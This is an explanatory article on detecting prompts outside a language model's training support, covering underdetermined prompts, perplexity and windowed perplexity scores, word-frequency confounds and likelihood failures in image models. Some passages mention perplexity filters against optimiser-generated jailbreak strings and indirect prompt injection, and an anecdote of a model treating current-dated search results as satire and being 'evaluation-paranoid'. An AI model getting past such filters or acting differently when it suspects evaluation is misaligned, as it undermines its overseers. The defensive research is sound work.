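# Detecting when a prompt falls outside a language model's training support

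## What it means for a prompt to lie outside the training support

A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Its developers train it by adjusting its parameters until it gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually follow in a large body of existing text, the training corpus. The trained model returns probabilities for any prompt, whether or not the corpus contains evidence about how that prompt continues, and the output looks the same either way.

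Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs that come from a different distribution than some reference data. Much of the work concerns image classifiers. For text, *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora et al., 2021) reported "little consensus on the formal definition" of an OOD example. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry et al., 2024) still said that even defining the term "is not obvious" for complex real-world data. The natural definition, that a prompt is OOD when it falls outside the support of the training distribution, fails when applied to a language model.

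### Why the strict notion of support fails

In mathematics the support of a distribution over strings is the set of strings with non-zero probability. A language model assigns probabilities to whole strings as well as to single tokens, through the chain rule:

P(x₁x₂…xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)

If "The" has probability 0.05 as a first word, "cat" has 0.01 after "The", and "sat" has 0.2 after "The cat", then the three-word text has probability 0.0001. Such products shrink quickly, so practitioners add the natural logarithms of the probabilities instead. The sum, about −9.2 nats in this example, is the text's log-likelihood. Perplexity, which is more commonly quoted, is the exponential of the negative average log-likelihood per token.

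Each factor in the product comes out of a softmax, the last step of the model's computation. The network computes a score z(v) for every token v in its vocabulary, takes the exponential of each score, and divides by the total:

P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), with the sum over all tokens u

Apart from numerical rounding, the softmax gives every token a positive probability after every prompt, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive. Every string therefore has positive probability too, so the model's strict support is the set of all strings, and no prompt lies outside it.

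Training also encourages a model to hedge by leaving a little probability on every word. As Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) point out in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, the loss on an observed word is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. They model each next-word distribution as a mixture, λP\* + (1 − λ)Q, where P\* is the true distribution, Q is close to uniform and λ is close to 1. This is an idealisation, as they say, but it separates words that could really come next from words that have probability only because of the hedge, which the model's output blends together.

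Hewitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of what followed the four words before it. They mixed its predictions with a uniform distribution and sampled from the result. The text stayed locally coherent until the sampler picked a word that had never followed the previous four in the training data. The model then had no counts for the new four-word history, and the output became a string of unrelated words. A zero count shows where a 5-gram model has no training evidence, but a neural network keeps no such counts.

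If the support included only text that occurs word for word in the training corpus, nearly every long prompt would fall outside it. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) searched the Pile, a public training corpus of 334 billion tokens, for passages from 500 Reddit and scientific documents written after the Pile's collection date. They class both kinds of text as in-distribution for the Pile, yet 98% of the documents' 10-token sequences and 100% of their 100-token sequences were missing from it. The longest match was 66 tokens. Long matches do occur where documents have duplicates. In the Pile's own validation set, 13.6% of documents shared a 100-token passage with the training portion.

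The model's support includes every prompt, but almost nothing a user would type appears verbatim in the training corpus. Neither fact has much to do with whether the model has a basis for its prediction.

### Underdetermined prompts

A more useful notion starts from the predictors that are consistent with the training text. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, develop it using a toy language in which every string has equal numbers of a's and b's, with all the a's first. A prompt such as "abaa" already breaks the ordering rule, so it has probability zero under the distribution that generated the training data, but a model trained on the language will still continue it somehow.

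The usual measure of fit does not register how. Write p for the distribution that produced the text and q for the model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q is the average, over texts drawn from p, of log p(x) − log q(x), in other words the extra loss that q incurs compared with a perfect predictor. Suppose that q agrees with p everywhere except after one prompt x. By the chain rule the divergence is then

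KL = p(x) · D

where D is the divergence between the two sets of continuations after x. If p(x) is zero the whole term vanishes, and q can do anything at all after x without any loss in fit. More data from p would not help, since x never turns up in it.

Reizinger and colleagues tested this by training Transformers (the standard architecture of current language models) on the toy language and giving them prompts of eight symbols that broke the ordering rule. After ordinary training, the completed string still had equal numbers of a's and b's in 43.7% of cases over 20 runs. They then trained two more models with an extra loss term, which rewarded keeping the rule in one model and breaking it in the other. All three reached the same minimal test loss, but their accuracies on the broken prompts differed widely. The training data therefore did not determine the 43.7%, which reflects the tendencies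 of the architecture and the optimiser.

Few real prompts have probability exactly zero, and if every string has positive probability, a model that fits the training distribution perfectly must match it on the continuations of every prompt. But a nearly perfect fit can still be badly wrong on a very unlikely prompt. If p(x) = 10⁻²⁰ and the model's continuations differ from the true ones by as much as 50 nats, the formula gives a penalty of 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ nats, which no test set could detect. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. They start with an idealised training distribution that has this ability. For any tolerance ε > 0 and any sufficiently long list of examples, they construct a second distribution that is within ε of the first in KL divergence but gets the test item wrong.

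As a working definition, a prompt is *underdetermined* if predictors that fit the training text equally well, to within some small tolerance, give different continuations for it. The *training support* is the set of prompts for which the training text constrains the prediction.

The definition must also restrict which predictors count. Suppose a corpus contains thousands of correct additions but not "347 + 586 =". A predictor that has learned to add will continue with 933. A predictor that adds correctly everywhere except on this sum fits the corpus just as well. If predictors with such exceptions count, every new prompt is underdetermined and the notion is useless. Inspired by Solomonoff's theory of induction, Mészáros and colleagues suggest that a rational predictor should extrapolate the simplest theories consistent with the training data. Addition without an exception is simpler than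 addition with one, so the answer is 933. Their ideal predictor is uncomputable, as Solomonoff's is, so any practical method has to use a cruder substitute, such as a handful of trained models.

### Three questions about a prompt

People often confuse three questions about a prompt: whether it occurred in the training set, whether it is improbable under the distribution behind the training text compared with ordinary text of the same length, and whether the training data determine how it should continue. The licence in the table below is a real example from the Pile, where Merrill and colleagues found one 64-token stretch of it about 45,000 times. The string "bbaab" comes from Mészáros and colleagues, and the other rows are illustrations.

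| Prompt | In the training set? | Improbable? | Do the data settle the continuation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opening of the Apache software licence | Yes, very often | No | Yes |
| "Lot 219, a pewter jug, sold for", which occurs once | Yes | No | No |
| "347 + 586 =", absent from the corpus | No | No | Yes |
| Forty random letters, written out twice and begun a third time | No | Yes | Yes |
| An ordinary news page dated 2031 | No | Only at the date | No |
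| "bbaab", for a model of the a-then-b language | No | Yes, probability zero | No |

The random letters are about as unlikely as text can be, but a corpus contains many passages that repeat themselves, so a good predictor will continue the repetition. The pewter jug is the reverse case, because the corpus contains the line together with a price, but one price is little evidence of the range of prices that might follow such a line. A predictor that has memorised the price and gives it probability 0.9 gains only 4.5 nats over one that spreads its probability across many prices and gives it 0.01, which is negligible in a corpus of billions of tokens. Finding the prompt in the training data would not show that the memorised answer is the one to trust.

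### A news page dated 2031

The news page in the table is an invented example that presents the difficulty without any unusual language. In it, every document in the training corpus is dated 2024 or earlier, although some of the novels are set later. The prompt is the top of a regional newspaper's page, with a headline about bus fares, a reporter's name, and the date 14 March 2031.

One predictor, the continuing-world predictor, relies on layout. It continues anything that looks like a news page as news and uses the date only to identify the year, so it continues the prompt with a council vote and the price of a day ticket. The other, the fiction predictor, relies on the date. In the corpus, scenes set after 2024 belong to novels, satire and speculation, so it treats a date after 2024 as a sign of fiction and continues the prompt with a fleet of driverless buses that has stopped taking orders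 from the council.

The two predictors assign the same probability as each other to every training document. Both continue a novel set in 2040 as a novel, because it has the layout of a novel and a late date, and both continue a news page from 2019 as news. They differ only when a page has the layout of news and a date after 2024, a combination that never occurs in the corpus. Another trillion tokens from before 2025 would not distinguish them. If a news page dated 2031 really comes from that year, the continuing-world predictor is right, but if someone typed it in 2024 as a writing exercise, the fiction predictor is right.

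Real models learn a boundary near the end of their training data. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 base models (trained only on next-token prediction) prompts of the form "In 1960 there", varied the year, and noted where present and future verbs overtook past ones. On average, the switch came within 0.85 years of the end of the training data. Stating a different year in the prompt had a 94.6% success rate at changing the year models gave when asked, but only a 1.7% success rate at moving the switch in tense. A date in a prompt can evidently change one part of a model's behaviour without changing another. The experiment does not test whether models continue late-dated news as fiction.

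There are only anecdotes on that point, mostly about Google's Gemini 3. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, quotes written reasoning in which the model labels search results dated 2026 "alternate reality or satire", though the user who posted it reports that the final answers were nearly always reasonable. The post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes similar reasoning about a nonfiction newsletter, and Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) recounts a test by the researcher Andrej Karpathy in which the model kept responding that the year was 2024. Gemini 3 is a chat product with a good deal of training on top of next-token prediction, so these anecdotes don't show what a plain predictor would do.

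The question matters in practice to anyone who conditions a predictor, that is, prompts it with the start of a document they would like to read. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider prompting a model for the contents of an AI safety forum in 2050, in the hope of getting future research early. The model may instead produce what somebody writing today would put under that date, and their best guess was that the models of the time mostly did so. In their informal trials, a GPT-3.5 model often classified newspaper excerpts as inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, but the same article might fail with the date 2050 and pass with 2100. Such inconsistent results would be expected if the training text doesn't determine the answer, though a few queries to one fine-tuned model are weak evidence.

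Hubinger and colleagues propose training on documents in date order, or tagging each one with its date and source, so that training influences how the model interprets a late date. They also warn that if we know only that a model learned to predict, we cannot safely use it for anything, because its behaviour off-distribution could be arbitrary. A method that flagged the 2050 prompt would at least alert the user that the answer depends on how the model happened to generalise.

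### Scores, thresholds and two sources of uncertainty

Such a method usually gives each prompt a single number, the detector score, and flags the prompt if its score lies beyond a threshold. Moving the threshold to catch more OOD prompts also raises more false alarms, so researchers prefer a summary that does not depend on the choice of threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard one, the AUROC, which is the area under a curve that plots the share of OOD examples caught against the share of in-distribution examples wrongly flagged as the threshold moves.

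The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the chance that a random OOD example gets a higher OOD score than a random in-distribution example, with ties counted as half. If two OOD texts score 5 and 3 and two in-distribution texts score 4 and 1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0.

The result depends on how much the OOD examples differ from the reference data. Near OOD data differ slightly, as one newspaper differs from another, while far OOD data differ greatly, as chat transcripts differ from newspapers. In both cases the AUROC measures how well a score separates two collections that an experimenter has chosen, so a high AUROC does not show that the score can identify prompts whose continuation the training text does not determine.

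Many detector scores measure uncertainty, and a prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for someone who knows the true distribution, because several continuations are possible. For example, top-p sampling keeps the most likely words until they cover a set share of the probability, and Hewitt and colleagues found that it kept over ten thousand candidates from GPT-2 after the single word "The". More training text would not reduce these to one. Epistemic uncertainty, which includes the doubt about an underdetermined prompt, comes from not knowing the true distribution, and more text of the right sort would remove it.

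You can't tell from a single next-token distribution which of the two is present. The wide spread after "The" is correct, while on the 2031 page the two predictors could each put 95% on a different next word. Li and colleagues describe a similar problem with image classifiers. A classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs may label an airplane with full confidence, yet be unsure about an ambiguous picture from its own training distribution.

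## Scoring a prompt by its perplexity

The simplest detector score is the prompt's perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to the prompt's tokens. Training raises the probability of text that resembles the corpus, so a prompt with unusually high perplexity may be unlike anything in the corpus. Computing perplexity requires one run of the model and no access to the training data.

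### The computation

For a prompt of N tokens, x₁ to x_N, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the prompt through the model once, with a start-of-text marker in front so that the first token has something to follow. The model returns a next-token distribution at every position.
2. At each position, look up the probability of the token that actually comes next and take its negative logarithm. This is the token's surprisal, in nats.
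3. Average the surprisals over the N tokens.
4. Take the exponential of the average.
5. Flag the prompt if the result is above a threshold.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to the formula

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) )

In the earlier example, "The cat sat", the words have probabilities 0.05, 0.01 and 0.2. Their surprisals are 3.0, 4.6 and 1.6 nats, which average 3.07 nats and give a perplexity of 21.5. The model predicted these words about as well as someone choosing at random from 21 or 22 equally likely words at each step.

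Some detectors skip the exponential in step 4, including the one in *Multi-Level Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022). This doesn't change the AUROC, because the exponential keeps prompts in the same order. Skipping the division by N would matter, because every extra token lowers the log-likelihood and a threshold on the undivided sum would mostly flag long prompts.

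The threshold has to come from reference text. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) set it at the highest perplexity of any prompt in a reference collection, so the filter passed the whole collection. A stricter choice is the 95th percentile, which flags 5% of the reference text by construction and about 5% of new text of the same kind.

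The false-alarm rate on other kinds of text is unpredictable. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics may have high perplexity even when nothing is wrong. Perplexity also varies between programming languages. In *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025), Shell scripts had the highest perplexity under all 18 models tested. That comparison ranked the languages within each model because raw perplexities are not comparable between models. A threshold is therefore valid only for the model and kind of text it was set on.

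A prompt's perplexity depends partly on its length. The first few tokens are hard to predict because they have little context, as *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) explains, and they make up a larger share of a short prompt. Splitting a document that is too long for the model's context causes the same problem, because the first tokens of each piece are cut off from the text before them. Overlapping the pieces reduces the effect.

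### The prompt's perplexity and the output's

Papers use "perplexity" for a score computed on the prompt's tokens, as above, and also for one computed on an answer's tokens given the prompt. The answer may be the model's own output or a known correct one.

The perplexity of a prompt and the perplexity of a model's output can both help predict how well the model will do. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (2025) found that Qwen and Llama models succeeded in a larger share of their 16 attempts at a mathematics problem when the problem statement had lower perplexity. Output perplexity is somewhat useful for predicting the quality of a summary, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) found a much weaker relation on out-of-distribution documents.

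The output's perplexity would help little with the news page dated 2031, because the continuing-world predictor and the fiction predictor could both give their own continuations a low perplexity. The prompt's perplexity is at least computed on text that includes the date.

### How one token disappears in an average

Suppose the page has 200 tokens and, with an ordinary date, an average loss of 2.5 nats per token, or 500 nats in total. Changing the year to 2031 adds 7 nats to the loss on one date token. This raises the average from 2.5 to 507/200 = 2.535, and the perplexity from about 12.2 to 12.6. One or two unusual surnames would raise it just as much. The high loss on the token that makes the prompt underdetermined is visible in step 2, but averaging over all the tokens in step 3 obscures it.

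A few poorly predicted tokens affect the average loss even less in a longer text. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) examined government reports of about 32,000 tokens and identified the tokens that a reference model could predict easily from the full document but much less easily from the nearest 4,096 tokens. These made up 1.42% of all the tokens. If the loss on each of them rose by one nat, the average loss would rise by 0.014 nats.

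*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can get an answer wrong even when the correct answer has low perplexity. The proof covers a broad class of Transformers that copy strings of zeros and ones. If such a model copies ever longer prefixes of some string with near-certainty, then at every sufficiently large length there is another string that it copies wrongly, although the log-perplexity of the correct copy is close to zero. The experiments use a row of zeros and the same row with a one at the end. As the row gets longer, the model's predictions for the two inputs converge, so it gets the last bit wrong, but this error has little effect on the log-perplexity, which is averaged over all the tokens. Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose model, showed the same trend with considerable noise.

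The worst-window score cuts the prompt into short windows, computes the perplexity of each and keeps the highest, rather than averaging over the whole prompt. *SCI-Defense* (2026), a filter for product descriptions written to manipulate a model's rankings, uses non-overlapping windows of 10 tokens so that a long natural description cannot dilute a short adversarial string. Jain and colleagues also used 10-token windows.

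With a 10-token window, the date raises its window's average surprisal from 2.5 to 3.2 nats, and the perplexity from 12.2 to 24.5. Ordinary windows also vary a lot, however. As a rough model, suppose that token surprisals are independent and exponentially distributed with a mean of 2.5 nats. The highest average among the page's 20 windows will then typically be about 4.1 nats even with an ordinary date, so the window containing "2031" probably won't have the highest average on its page. Scoring single tokens doesn't solve the problem either. If the date token now has a surprisal of 9.5 nats, then under the same model an ordinary page should contain four or five tokens with surprisals at least that high, such as surnames, street names and the first word of a quotation.

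One could isolate the date's effect by scoring the page twice, once with 2031 and once with 2024, and seeing where the scores differ. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) similarly compares pairs of prompts that differ in a few pivotal words and measures how much of the difference in perplexity comes from those words. But comparing the two dates requires someone to already suspect that the date matters.

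Window scores work well when many improbable tokens come in a row. Jain and colleagues found that the whole-prompt filter and the window filter both caught nearly all the nonsense strings that an optimiser produced to get past chatbots' refusals. Averaged over five models, the whole-prompt filter wrongly flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions and the window filter 8.9%.

### Changes of style and changes of content

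The best-known test of what perplexity detects besides nonsense is the 2021 comparison in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, which distinguishes two ways a text classifier's inputs can change. In a background shift, the genre, style or topic changes but the features that determine the label stay much the same, as when a classifier of film reviews receives restaurant reviews. In a semantic shift, the features that determine the label change, for example because the text belongs to a category absent from training.

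Arora and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the text of each reference dataset and used its perplexity as one detector score. The other score was the highest probability that a RoBERTa classifier trained on the same data gave to any label, with a low value counting as a sign of OOD input. They tested both scores on 14 pairs of datasets, and then on eight "challenge" sets that other researchers had built to expose weaknesses in classifiers. The table shows some of the AUROCs. In MNLI, RTE and HANS, the task is to judge whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second.

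| Reference data | OOD data | Shift | Perplexity | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, five largest categories | News, the other categories | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| DBPedia, four classes | DBPedia, the other ten | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| SST-2 film reviews | Yelp business reviews | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| IMDB film reviews | Yelp business reviews | Background | 0.779 | 0.671 |
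| MNLI | RTE | Background | 0.680 | 0.765 |
| MNLI | HANS, built from templates | Background (challenge) | 0.983 | 0.550 |
| MNLI | MNLI with a phrase repeated five times | Background (challenge) | 0.196 | 0.516 |
| MNLI | Pairs made by swapping in an antonym | Semantic (challenge) | 0.045 | 0.553 |

Perplexity did better than classifier confidence on 11 of the 12 background pairs and worse on both semantic ones. This pattern is another effect of dilution, since most of the tokens in a news story carry style and general vocabulary, and only a few show its category. A better language model might not help much, because classifier confidence still generally did better on semantic shifts in a simulation with artificial data where the true density was known.

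Perplexity separated Yelp reviews from SST-2 almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.987, but the change it detected was harmless. The sentiment classifier trained on SST-2 labeled 94.4% of the Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 93.8% of its own test data. The SST-2 training data was enough for the classifier to label the Yelp reviews well, even though they looked different.

In the last two rows, perplexity did far worse than guessing because the detector mostly scored the altered examples as more familiar than the originals. Both sets contain a lot of repetition, which makes the later words easy to predict. Newer models have the same tendency. When *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) scored a handful of generated texts with OLMo2-13B, a text made up of repetitions had one of the two lowest perplexities, and a well-formed sentence with the word "carrot" in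 an odd place had the highest.

All the detectors in the 2021 comparison came from models fine-tuned on the reference dataset. GPT-2 had already been trained on a large general corpus, which may have included text like the OOD examples. Wu and colleagues suggest this is one reason fine-tuned models separate reference text from OOD text poorly, and they compared these models with ones trained from scratch on the reference data alone. Training from scratch raised the AUROC from 0.898 to 0.917 on a set of requests to a digital assistant, and from 0.754 to 0.875 on political newsgroup posts. A general-purpose model that scores its own prompts has no narrow reference dataset, so its perplexity can show, at best, whether a prompt resembles the pre-training corpus.

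### Perplexity against the training corpus

When a model's training corpus is public, one can check whether a prompt's perplexity reflects how closely it resembles the training data. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* using OLMo, whose training corpus, Dolma, is open to search. They made altered versions of a collection of short true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating the statements, reordering the clauses ("Much to learn, you still have"), or translating them into French and Spanish. For each version, they computed the average perplexity under OLMo 7B Instruct. They also counted how often each six-token sequence in a statement occurs in Dolma, averaged the counts over the statement and took the logarithm.

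The two measures had a correlation of −0.69, so versions with rarer sequences tended to have higher perplexity. But the correlation was calculated from only twelve points, and a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to −0.9. Each point is also an average over a whole dataset, so the result supports using perplexity to compare collections of statements, as Haller and colleagues do. A detector has to score one prompt at a time.

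In their main experiment, Haller and colleagues used truthfulness probes to study how a model's hidden states change as perplexity rises. A truthfulness probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a statement is true from the model's hidden state at the statement's last token. They trained a new probe for each altered version of the statements, so that a drop in accuracy would reflect a change in the hidden states rather than a probe being used outside its own training data. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the unaltered statements, but their AUROC fell as perplexity rose.

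The table shows the slope of that fall for the non-linear probe on the original statements (True-False) and three question-answering benchmarks. The slopes are in the paper's standardised units, so they are useful for comparing models but can't be read as AUROC points.

| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.29 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −1.37 | −0.38 | −0.50 | −0.49 |
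| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |

Most models got worse on unfamiliar-looking statements, and the largest Llama model got worse fastest. The Gemma slopes are all within about one standard error of zero, so the claim that every model degrades looks too strong. For OLMo on the True-False statements, the slope was −1.37 with perplexity (as in the table) and 0.91 with Dolma counts. Both slopes indicate worse performance on less familiar text, because a higher count means the text is more familiar.

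Two results count against perplexity as a detector. Translating the statements into French or Spanish reduced the probes' performance more than the other alterations did, but it did not measurably raise the statements' perplexity, so a perplexity filter would have passed them. Among MMLU subjects, low perplexity was not associated with robustness. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B started at 0.80 for sociology and 0.81 for high-school US history. The history questions had much lower perplexity (6.3, against 16.0 for sociology) but a steeper slope (−1.80, against −0.57). They are also about ten times as long, which by itself tends to lower perplexity and may have made the probe's task harder.

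### How much of the score is word frequency

Some of a token's surprisal has nothing to do with the rest of the prompt. By the definition of conditional probability,

−log P(w | context) = −log P(w) − log [ P(w | context) / P(w) ]

The first term on the right is the word's unigram surprisal, which depends only on how common the word is. The logarithm after it is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more likely the context makes the word.

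*Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics* (2026) illustrates the split between a word's general frequency and its fit with the context using "The soup was seasoned with", followed by either "salt" or "coriander". Suppose, with invented numbers, that this context raises the probability of "salt" from 0.0001 to 0.2 and that of "coriander" from 0.000001 to 0.002. Each word becomes 2,000 times as likely, a PMI of 7.6 nats, so both fit the sentence equally well. But "salt" has a surprisal of 1.6 nats and "coriander" has 6.2. The 4.6-nat difference comes entirely from "coriander" being the rarer word, and it raises the prompt's perplexity.

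Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, measured how closely surprisal follows word frequency. They computed the surprisal of 15,155 metaphorically used words in English texts under all eight sizes of Pythia, a family of models with a public training corpus. The rank correlation between a word's surprisal and its rarity was between 0.40 and 0.61, and it was lower for the larger models. Rarity therefore accounted for 16% to 37% of the variation in surprisal rank (the square of the correlation). Early in training, the smallest model's surprisal depended almost entirely on word frequency. After 128 training steps, its correlation with rarity in the text processed so far was 0.95, and it then settled at around 0.60.

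The confound with word rarity had misled earlier work. Surprisal correlates with human ratings of how novel a metaphor is, but this may reflect the word's rarity rather than the model's sensitivity to an unusual use of it. In Momen and Zarrieß's data, rarity alone predicted the ratings better, with a correlation of 0.66 against 0.45 for the surprisal of the fully trained smallest model. Surprisal came closest to predicting the ratings as well as rarity did at the point in training when it tracked rarity almost exactly.

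These figures are for metaphorical content words and can't be assumed to hold for entire prompts, which also contain articles, punctuation and pieces of words. Surprisal also reflects more than word frequency. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) recorded how long 45 people looked at each word of Spanish texts, and found that surprisal still helped to explain the times after accounting for frequency and word length. The effect shrank as the model received less context, which is consistent with part of it coming from the context, but it never vanished.

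Studies of reading routinely include word frequency and length as separate controls, as *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) describes. The perplexity formula has no such controls, so a recipe with several uncommon spices can score higher than the page from 2031, whose words are nearly all common and whose date is strange only because of where it appears.

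## Why a high likelihood does not show that a prompt is familiar

The recipe with uncommon spices is a false alarm, since its perplexity is high even though a model can continue it well. Missing an unfamiliar prompt is a worse mistake for a detector, because the prompt passes without warning. A model can give unfamiliar text a higher likelihood than most of its training text, and this can happen for several reasons. Researchers first found this problem in image models.

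### House numbers and photographs

In 1994, Christopher Bishop suggested protecting a classifier by training a second model to estimate each input's likelihood under the training distribution, and rejecting inputs whose likelihood is low. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether modern generative models could detect unfamiliar inputs this way. They trained Glow, which computes the exact likelihood of a whole image, on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). They then scored images from SVHN (photographed house numbers), and repeated the test with FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

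The scores are in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood, divided by the number of pixel values. As with perplexity, a lower score means a more likely input.

| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
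| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |

The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN house numbers than to its own training images. The gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 test images was 1.075 bits per pixel value, or about 3,300 bits per image, since each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. The whole distribution of SVHN scores was shifted toward higher likelihood, so a few outliers did not cause the gap. Stopping training early would not have helped, because SVHN scored higher throughout training. A Glow model trained on SVHN does not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN.

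Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern with two other kinds of model, including PixelCNN, which predicts pixel values one after another, much as a language model predicts tokens. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows barely changed the result. The most likely inputs were images of a single colour, which scored 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model.

Their explanation was that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two collections have roughly the same average pixel values, but SVHN's values vary less, so its images lie nearer the middle of the distribution, where the density is high. They derived an approximate formula for a restricted version of Glow. Under this formula, the collection with the smaller variance gets the higher likelihood, whatever the model's parameters. As this explanation predicts, they found that reducing the contrast of the images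 raised the likelihood of both collections.

Tokens have no average value or variance, so this explanation can't apply to text as it stands. A more general version of it can.

### Predictable text gets a high likelihood

Let p be the distribution behind the training text and q the distribution behind some other kind of text. Suppose that the model has learned p perfectly. Its average loss on text from q is the average of −log p(x) over texts drawn from q. Adding and subtracting log q(x) splits this into two parts:

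Σ q(x) · [−log p(x)] = Σ q(x) · [−log q(x)] + Σ q(x) · log [q(x) / p(x)] = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

The first part, H(q), is the entropy of q, which is the loss that a perfect model of q would have on its own text. It is low for predictable text. The second is the KL divergence from q to p, the extra loss from using the wrong model. On the training distribution's own text the second part is zero and the average loss is H(p). Text from q therefore gets the higher average log-likelihood whenever

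KL(q‖p) < H(p) − H(q)

Suppose that ordinary prose has an entropy of 3.0 nats per token, and that a server log, which is mostly fixed phrases, has an entropy of 0.5. Suppose also that using a model of the prose to predict the log adds 1.5 nats per token to the loss. The model then has an average loss of 2.0 nats per token on the log, which is a perplexity of 7.4, compared with a perplexity of 20.1 on the prose.

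The KL divergence also measures how easily someone who knew both distributions could tell them apart. At 1.5 nats per token, 100 tokens of the log provide on average 150 nats of evidence that the log did not come from p, or odds of about 10⁶⁵ to one. Yet any perplexity threshold that accepts the prose would also accept the log.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, used this decomposition to explain the image results. Training can reduce a model's divergence from the data, but it cannot change the data's entropy. The decomposition applies to averages, whereas a detector scores single texts, so they added a bound for single texts. Let μ be the difference between the two average log-likelihoods and σ² the sum of their variances. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a random text from q has a higher log-likelihood than a random text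 from p is at least 1 − σ²/μ².

For 100 tokens each of the log and the prose, μ is 100 nats. If token surprisals are independent and exponentially distributed, as in the rough model used earlier for the 2031 page, the variances are 400 and 900. The log then has the lower perplexity with probability at least 1 − 1,300/10,000 = 0.87, so perplexity would have an AUROC of at most 0.13. With 1,000 tokens each, this upper bound falls to 0.013, so perplexity ranks the two in the wrong order more reliably when the prompts are longer.

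Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem left the relative size of the two parts to future work, because entropy is hard to estimate for data with so many dimensions. The table above allows a crude estimate, because a model's loss on its own kind of data is an upper limit on the entropy of that data. If we use this loss in place of the entropy, CIFAR-10 has 1.41 bits per dimension more entropy than SVHN (3.464 − 2.057). Scoring SVHN with the CIFAR-10 model instead of the SVHN model raises the loss by 0.33 bits per dimension (2.389 − 2.057). The difference in entropy is more than four times this increase. For clothing and digits, the corresponding figures are 1.70 and 0.57 bits.

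Text with low entropy can still have high perplexity, because the penalty can be large. The HANS sentence pairs in the 2021 comparison were generated from templates, so they are presumably very predictable to anyone who knows the templates. Perplexity still detected them with an AUROC of 0.983.

### The most probable sequence is not a typical one

Toss a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and toss it 100 times. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, whose log-likelihood is

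100 · log 0.9 = −10.5

A sequence with the expected 90 heads and 10 tails has a log-likelihood of

90 · log 0.9 + 10 · log 0.1 = −9.5 − 23.0 = −32.5

Suppose a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is flipped 100 times. Getting 100 heads is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with exactly 10 tails, but it would still happen only about once in 38,000 attempts. There are about 17 trillion sequences with exactly 10 tails, and together they have a probability of 13%. About 97% of all runs have between 4 and 16 tails, and so a log-likelihood between −45.7 and −19.3, while 100 heads has a log-likelihood of −10.5. A detector that flags only low likelihoods would treat 100 heads as the most familiar outcome possible.

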